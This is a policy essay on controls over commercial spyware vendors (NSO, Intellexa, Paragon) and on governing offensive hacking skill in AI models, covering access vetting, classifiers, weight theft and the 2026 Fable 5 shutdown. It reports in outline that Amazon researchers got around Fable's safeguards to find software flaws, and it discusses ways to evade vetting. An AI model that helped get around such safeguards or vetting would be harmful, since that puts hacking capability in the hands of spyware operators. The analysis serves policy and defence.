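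In January 2021 the press reported that NSO was considering a stock market listing at a value of $2 billion. In 2025 American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy it for several tens of millions of dollars, according to CTech's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. That is a drop of more than 95 per cent, though NSO had only hoped for the $2 billion, and the 2025 price may leave out some of the roughly $500 million that the company had borrowed.

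The listing was one of several causes. WhatsApp was already suing NSO, and in July 2021 a group of newspapers had published a long investigation of Pegasus's victims. In November, within weeks of the listing, Apple also sued NSO, and Israel reportedly shortened its list of approved buyers. The clearest effect of American pressure came in 2022, when the defence company L3Harris ended talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected.

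NSO has acted as if the listing hurt it. It spent at least $7.6 million on American lobbying between 2020 and 2024, by Panagiotopoulos's count. Its new chairman, David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel and once Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer, told Israel Hayom (2025) that the restrictions had harmed the company. The newspaper's broader claim that the American measures collapsed Israel's offensive cyber industry is too strong, since Paragon grew in the same years and found an American buyer.

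The list has two large gaps. It restricts sales to a company but does not forbid Americans to invest in it. In 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners invested in Saito Tech, formerly Candiru, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. The list also covers only foreign companies, so after NSO's sale to Americans, its listing could become irrelevant if the business moved into a new American company. Panagiotopoulos thinks this is part of the plan. Kabri reports in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* that executives hoped the sale would help end the blacklisting.

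In June 2026, The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described NSO as blacklisted by the United States. A committee from several departments decides whether to remove companies from the blacklist. The Trump administration rejected one attempt to remove NSO in 2025, and National Security Council officials turned away the company's lobbyists that May.

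### Sanctions on Intellexa

Treasury sanctions go much further than the Entity List. They freeze a target's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it, and foreign banks often refuse sanctioned customers. Treasury first imposed sanctions against Intellexa in March 2024 and added five people and one company that September.

Officials said in September that Intellexa had kept selling spyware after the first round of sanctions, and researchers had found signs of new customers in Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and the Emirates. Recorded Future's researchers found that use of Predator, Intellexa's spyware, then appeared to slow in 2025, though customers were still using it in Iraq and probably Pakistan, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. They also warned that Intellexa had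 changed how it names its web addresses, which makes its servers harder to find, so part of the apparent slowdown may be due to better hiding.

In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on Sara Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi, three of the seven people it had listed. Dilian and the companies stayed on the list. According to an explanation that CyberScoop obtained, the removal was part of the normal process after a petition for reconsideration. Such petitions are routine, and people would have no reason to change if sanctions could never be lifted. But the Treasury did not publish evidence that the three had left the business, and sanctions need such evidence to work as a deterrent.

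Visa bans are the least visible measure. In February 2024 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to people who misuse spyware or profit from its misuse, and to their close relatives. Two months later it applied the policy to 13 people. It named none of them, because American law keeps visa records confidential. A ban could matter a good deal to a founder who needs to meet investors in New York, but the public can't tell whether the bans have changed anyone's behaviour.

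### WhatsApp against NSO

The WhatsApp case shows what a private company can achieve against a vendor. In May 2025 a California jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, of which only $444,719 was compensation for the cost of dealing with the attack and the rest was punitive damages. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, in line with Supreme Court guidance that a higher ratio is seldom fair. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reports a final judgment of $4,447,190, including the compensation.

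The sums involved favour vendors. In its lawsuit against NSO, WhatsApp could claim its own expenses, mostly its engineers' time, but not the harm to the people whose phones NSO's customers had targeted. NSO's recorded spending on lobbying was higher than the judgment against it.

The injunction is a greater threat, because it also requires NSO to destroy code that uses WhatsApp. NSO argued that this "could well force it out of business entirely", according to CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*. NSO had reason to exaggerate because it wanted the court to suspend the order, but many targets use WhatsApp, so the loss would be real. Smalley's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp* reports that in December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the appeal, apart from a pause of up to 45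 days in which NSO could ask a higher court to suspend it.

The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in May 2026, when the Committee to Protect Journalists joined ten other groups in asking the court to keep the injunction (CPJ, 2026). The court does not seem to have ruled since.

In June 2026 WhatsApp tried to enforce the order by asking Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over the new phishing attempts. Its evidence came from one Meta engineer, who had linked 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO by their technical traces. On 16 October Hamilton refused because the evidence was not "clear and convincing" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had taken what the judge called a "calculated risk" by withholding details of how the engineer made the link, fearing that NSO would learn to avoid detection.

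The ruling does not find that NSO obeyed the order. WhatsApp must still choose between revealing its detection methods in court and leaving its case unproven. Apple faced a similar choice when it dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024. Courts can accept sealed evidence, but the defendant's side normally gets to test it, and NSO's business depends on evading such methods.

### Washington as a customer

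Executive Order 14093, which Joe Biden signed in March 2023, uses the government's power as a buyer. Federal agencies may not "make operational use" of commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the government, or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or person (quoted in Lee, Brown and Ansari, 2025). Agencies may still buy such spyware for testing, their heads can waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances, and the order does not apply to state and city police.

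Paragon's contract with the immigration agency ICE tested the executive order. According to a 2026 letter from Senator Gary Peters, published by the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2026), ICE signed the $2 million contract in September 2024, and a stop-work order followed in October while the White House reviewed the deal. ICE reactivated the contract in August 2025, under the new administration, although the text of the executive order had not changed.

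In April 2026 ICE (2026) told Congress that the department complied with all the order's requirements. CyberScoop reports that ICE's acting director had certified the technology himself, so the agency that wanted the tool also judged whether it was safe. The department acknowledged that ICE investigators were using a "specific tool", according to Rep. Summer Lee, but did not supply the documents she had asked for.

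The Paragon contract had closed on 20 January, and ICE had signed no other with the company, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). ICE had therefore told Congress about its tool more than two months after the contract ended. It may have been using another product, or getting Graphite through another firm, such as Paragon's new parent REDLattice. DHS would not say whether ICE still had access through a third party.

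The present administration's policy is clearer from its actions than from any statement. It has reportedly decided to keep Executive Order 14093, and it turned NSO away in 2025. It also revived the Paragon contract and lifted three of the Intellexa sanctions. *Trump admin empowers private US firms to go after transnational cybercriminals* (Robles, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in August 2026 invited vetted American companies to act against foreign cybercriminals under federal direction. The memo expands the lawful work open to American companies with offensive skills, though it is not about spyware sales. The pattern, if there is one, is that American ownership counts for more than it did under Biden.

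### A code for governments

The Pall Mall Process began in February 2024 and produced its code of practice for states in April 2025. Besides the paragraph on departing officials, the code recommends that governments control exports, oversee their own use of intrusion tools and hold abusers to account, but it has no inspectors. Greece, Italy and Poland were among the first to sign, and people in all three have accused the state of spying on them with such tools. Israel did not sign at the time. The code could still be useful when governments with a poor record of using these tools sign it, because their courts and parliaments can cite it as a standard.

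Unlike earlier documents such as the State Department's 2023 principles, the code names resellers, distributors and brokers. Graham and colleagues find that it gives little attention to what these intermediaries do. They hope a separate code for industry, now in preparation, will be more precise.

Vendors can also use the process for publicity. NSO highlights its participation in its latest transparency report, but French and British officials told Panagiotopoulos that they had never invited the company. NSO had answered a public consultation open to anyone.

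### Did the trade move?

Many companies changed their names or moved before the controls, so the controls probably didn't cause those changes. Candiru took its latest name in 2020, a year before the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, and the department listed its earlier names too. QuaDream's sales company in Cyprus dates from 2017, and Intellexa spread across several countries from 2018. These companies were more likely avoiding Israeli licensing, publicity or taxes. Appin became Sunkissed Organic Farms without ever being on the Entity List. In September 2026, Sen. Ron Wyden and other American lawmakers wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to add the company under both names.

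Some of the industry did move in response to the controls. Press reports from late 2024 described Israeli exploit researchers opening companies in Barcelona, partly because Israeli licences had become harder to get and partly because they liked living there. Graham and colleagues describe "stepping stone" countries, whose loose rules suit resellers. American buyers acquired Paragon and NSO, which brings the two companies under American law but also closer to American customers.

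The view that controls raised costs for the worst vendors fits NSO well and Intellexa fairly well. QuaDream supports it less clearly, because the company reportedly closed within days of being exposed by Citizen Lab, though Israel's shorter export list had probably already lost it customers. The view that the trade moved elsewhere fits the researchers, whose skills remained in demand, and the buyers. In April 2023 British intelligence estimated that at least 80 countries had bought commercial spyware. Its more recent estimate, which covers intrusion tools and services, is about 100.

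That comparison is less damning than it looks, because a count of countries that have ever bought can only rise, even if each buys less. The number of current customers would be a better measure, and licensing authorities already have some of the data for it. Roberts and colleagues recommend that governments audit and publish their export licences. If Israel published just the number of licences per country for each year since 2020, outsiders could see whether the 2021 cut lasted.

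## What controls fit skills held in AI models?

Paragon says its spyware stops working within about 12 hours if a customer gets no updates. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut a customer off at once and read that customer's requests. No intelligence agency has that much control over a former officer's skill. The company keeps this control only while the model's weights (its trained parameters) stay on its servers.

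### Person, tool, weights or access

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to hack its opponents' phones. It could hire the researcher from the imaginary phone operation, buy a finished exploit, obtain the weights of a capable AI model, or open an account with a company that runs such a model.

| What the control acts on | What the ministry can copy | Who can see the transfer | Can anyone withdraw it? |
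|---|---|---|---|
| A trained person | What she teaches, over months or years | Her new employer, and her old agency if she reports the job | No, though a law can limit the jobs she takes |
| A finished tool | All of it, in seconds | Often nobody, until a victim finds it | Only if the manufacturer fixes the flaw or a vendor stops the updates |
| A model's weights | All of them, if it has the computers to run them | The laboratory, if it notices the copying | No |
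| Access to a model as a service | The model's answers, but not the model | The company that runs it, request by request | Yes, at once |

Stolen model weights are almost as easy to move as a stolen exploit, and they stay useful for longer because anyone who has them can use the model to look for new flaws.

Closing an account does not take back what the customer has already received, including any exploits the model wrote. The customer may also have used the answers to train its own model. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary may get what it needs from a public model without obtaining the weights.

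### Vetted customers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive work. Both versions use the same underlying model, so only extra software and a contract keep the public from using one of the world's most capable hacking systems.

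Much of that software consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws in a program. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless too, to leave a margin for error. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days so its staff can look for misuse the classifiers missed.

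OpenAI's programme for security specialists, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026 with an automated identity check. It later added higher tiers for people who verify more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Under OpenAI's terms, an organisation must apply and describe its work. It may use the models only for defensive and authorised purposes, may not share or resell its access, and must report suspected misuse. OpenAI can suspend a customer whenever it considers this necessary. Participants include Bank of America, BlackRock, Citi and Cisco, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Customers whose data OpenAI does not store may get less access, because OpenAI cannot see how they use the models.

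These checks establish who applicants are and what they say they do. A spyware vendor could describe its work as authorised security testing, and many of its requests would look like a penetration tester's. OpenAI might later catch the vendor through a pattern of requests or a complaint. There seem to be no public figures on how many applicants either company has refused or expelled, so outsiders can't tell how strict the vetting is.

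OpenAI's government tier prohibits all offensive operations. A military command that wants to use a model for attacks therefore needs a separate agreement, another supplier, or an open-weight model whose supplier sets no conditions on its use.

### Keeping the weights

A 2024 RAND study, co-written by Dan Lahav of Irregular, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the servers. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

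The speed limit works because weights are large. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy them, which gives security staff a long time to notice. A two-person rule might have stopped Peter Williams, but it does much less against two employees who work together or a state that has recruited a senior engineer.

American export law currently adds little protection. The Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Some specialists say the rule is still law but not enforced, which has the same practical effect. It never covered open-weight models, because export controls can't contain files that anyone can download.

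### The order and the letter

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It has the NSA's director use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and to choose those partners together with officials. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. The order states that its section on new models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

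Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everybody.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the one exploit demonstration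 in Amazon's report.

Anthropic was testing its own disputed product, but the government does not seem to have published any tests. Anthropic says the same trick could not have unlocked abilities that weaker models lack, but the comparison does not settle this.

On 26 June Commerce restored access to Mythos for a list of "more than 100 American institutions", according to *The Once and Future Fable 5*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. According to DW, Anthropic had also agreed to report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for future models, and Commerce can reimpose the controls if it doesn't.

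The legal basis was weak because when a company runs a model as a service, the weights stay in the country and only questions and answers cross the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority at least plausible. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Its letter also restricted every foreign national but cited a provision about military intelligence in only a few named countries. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

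### Is it licensing?

The Commerce letter imposed a licence on two models, but it is unclear whether a wider licensing system has followed. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company opposed making government vetting of its customers permanent. Twelve days later the press reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government was now deciding who got early access, a choice it had previously left to the companies. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

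The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, can see the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had argued this at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He thinks no single step amounts to licensing, but a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will treat the next request as an order. He also worries that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other. The centre is a left-leaning think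 tank that often criticises Trump, but some people on the other side agree about the licensing. Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, called its handling of Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", as quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

Conner's description fits the few companies with the strongest closed models. A refusal would be the best test of whether the framework is voluntary, but none of these companies is publicly known to have refused a request since June. Unlike a normal licensing system, the framework has no published criteria and no way to appeal. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent process. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also argues for a process that would bind the next administration.

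### When laboratory staff leave

Some people at each laboratory know how to give a model offensive skill, including how to build the practice networks, which successes to reward during training, and which of their colleagues' attempts failed. Much of this knowledge can't be recovered from the model's weights. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's improvement to the later stages of training, so someone with this knowledge and enough computing power could probably make a downloaded model much better at hacking. Such a person holds dangerous know-how in the same sense as an exploit developer, though most laboratory employees do not.

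Employees can also use models before anyone outside the company does. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, points out that the most capable models are ones companies have just trained and have not disclosed. An employee with access to one could ask it for exploits without stealing anything, so a company has to monitor its staff's requests as well as its customers'.

AI laboratory staff seem to face no equivalent of the 30-month ban and reporting duty for former American intelligence officers. Most have no security clearance, as *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* notes, so they have not signed the government's lifelong secrecy agreement. They sign confidentiality agreements with their employers, but breaking one normally leads to a lawsuit, not a prosecution. California law generally prevents employers from stopping a researcher from joining a competitor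 immediately.

Criminal law covers stolen files. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. An American who helped a foreign army build hacking agents would probably also need a licence under the arms rules that prosecutors used after Project Raven. Those rules would not normally cover a foreign researcher who went home and did the same work.

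The government's main intervention on laboratory staff so far restricted them by nationality. For two weeks in June, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use the new models, while an American colleague could have resigned and moved to Abu Dhabi without telling any official. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out the researchers needed to fix a model's problems and, if it lasted, drive away foreign talent.

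Requiring only the people who train models for offensive work to report foreign jobs would be much less burdensome than banning them from taking those jobs, and it would give officials some idea of where the knowledge goes. A ban is harder to justify because nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much of their progress depends on former employees of American ones.

### Who gains from a delay?

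Supporters of restricted access argue that it lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model. Epoch AI estimates that defenders have about six or seven months before people can download one. Makers of industrial control systems take an average of 150 days to issue a fix, so at that pace they could finish in time only for flaws found in the first few weeks. The delay helps much more with phones and browsers, which mostly update themselves.

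Restricted access also helps only the defenders who get it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that the government has not published how it chose the approved organisations. The June order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, but there seems to be no public count of how many have. Volunteers who maintain free software such as Log4j are also easy to overlook. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its framework.

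Foreign defenders are in an even weaker position, because the June letter treated them all as a risk. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least one ally still gets access.

Critics of the June shutdown say it hurt defenders more than attackers. A researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called it an "own goal". But Anthropic's tests weaken this complaint. If older models could find the same flaws as Fable, defenders could have kept using them for that work during the nineteen days without it. The loss was probably greater for Mythos users with harder problems.

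Restrictions on American models may also send customers to Chinese ones, such as the model Hugging Face used after the July break-in. Trump's AI framework covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily and does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Washington could try to require licenses for publishing weights, at least for American companies. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks that courts might treat weights as protected speech, and that any licensing system should include safeguards for speech from the start.

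Both sides are partly right, because the delay is real but short and mostly benefits large American organisations. Admitting more defenders would spread the benefits, but each new account is one more that an attacker could steal or misuse. An automatic end date would also make sense, because a restriction does little once people can download an equivalent model.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* instead proposes requiring every frontier model to pass a government review before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now tests models that companies submit voluntarily. Its budget is $15 million, about a seventh of what the start-up Twenty raised in a single funding round.
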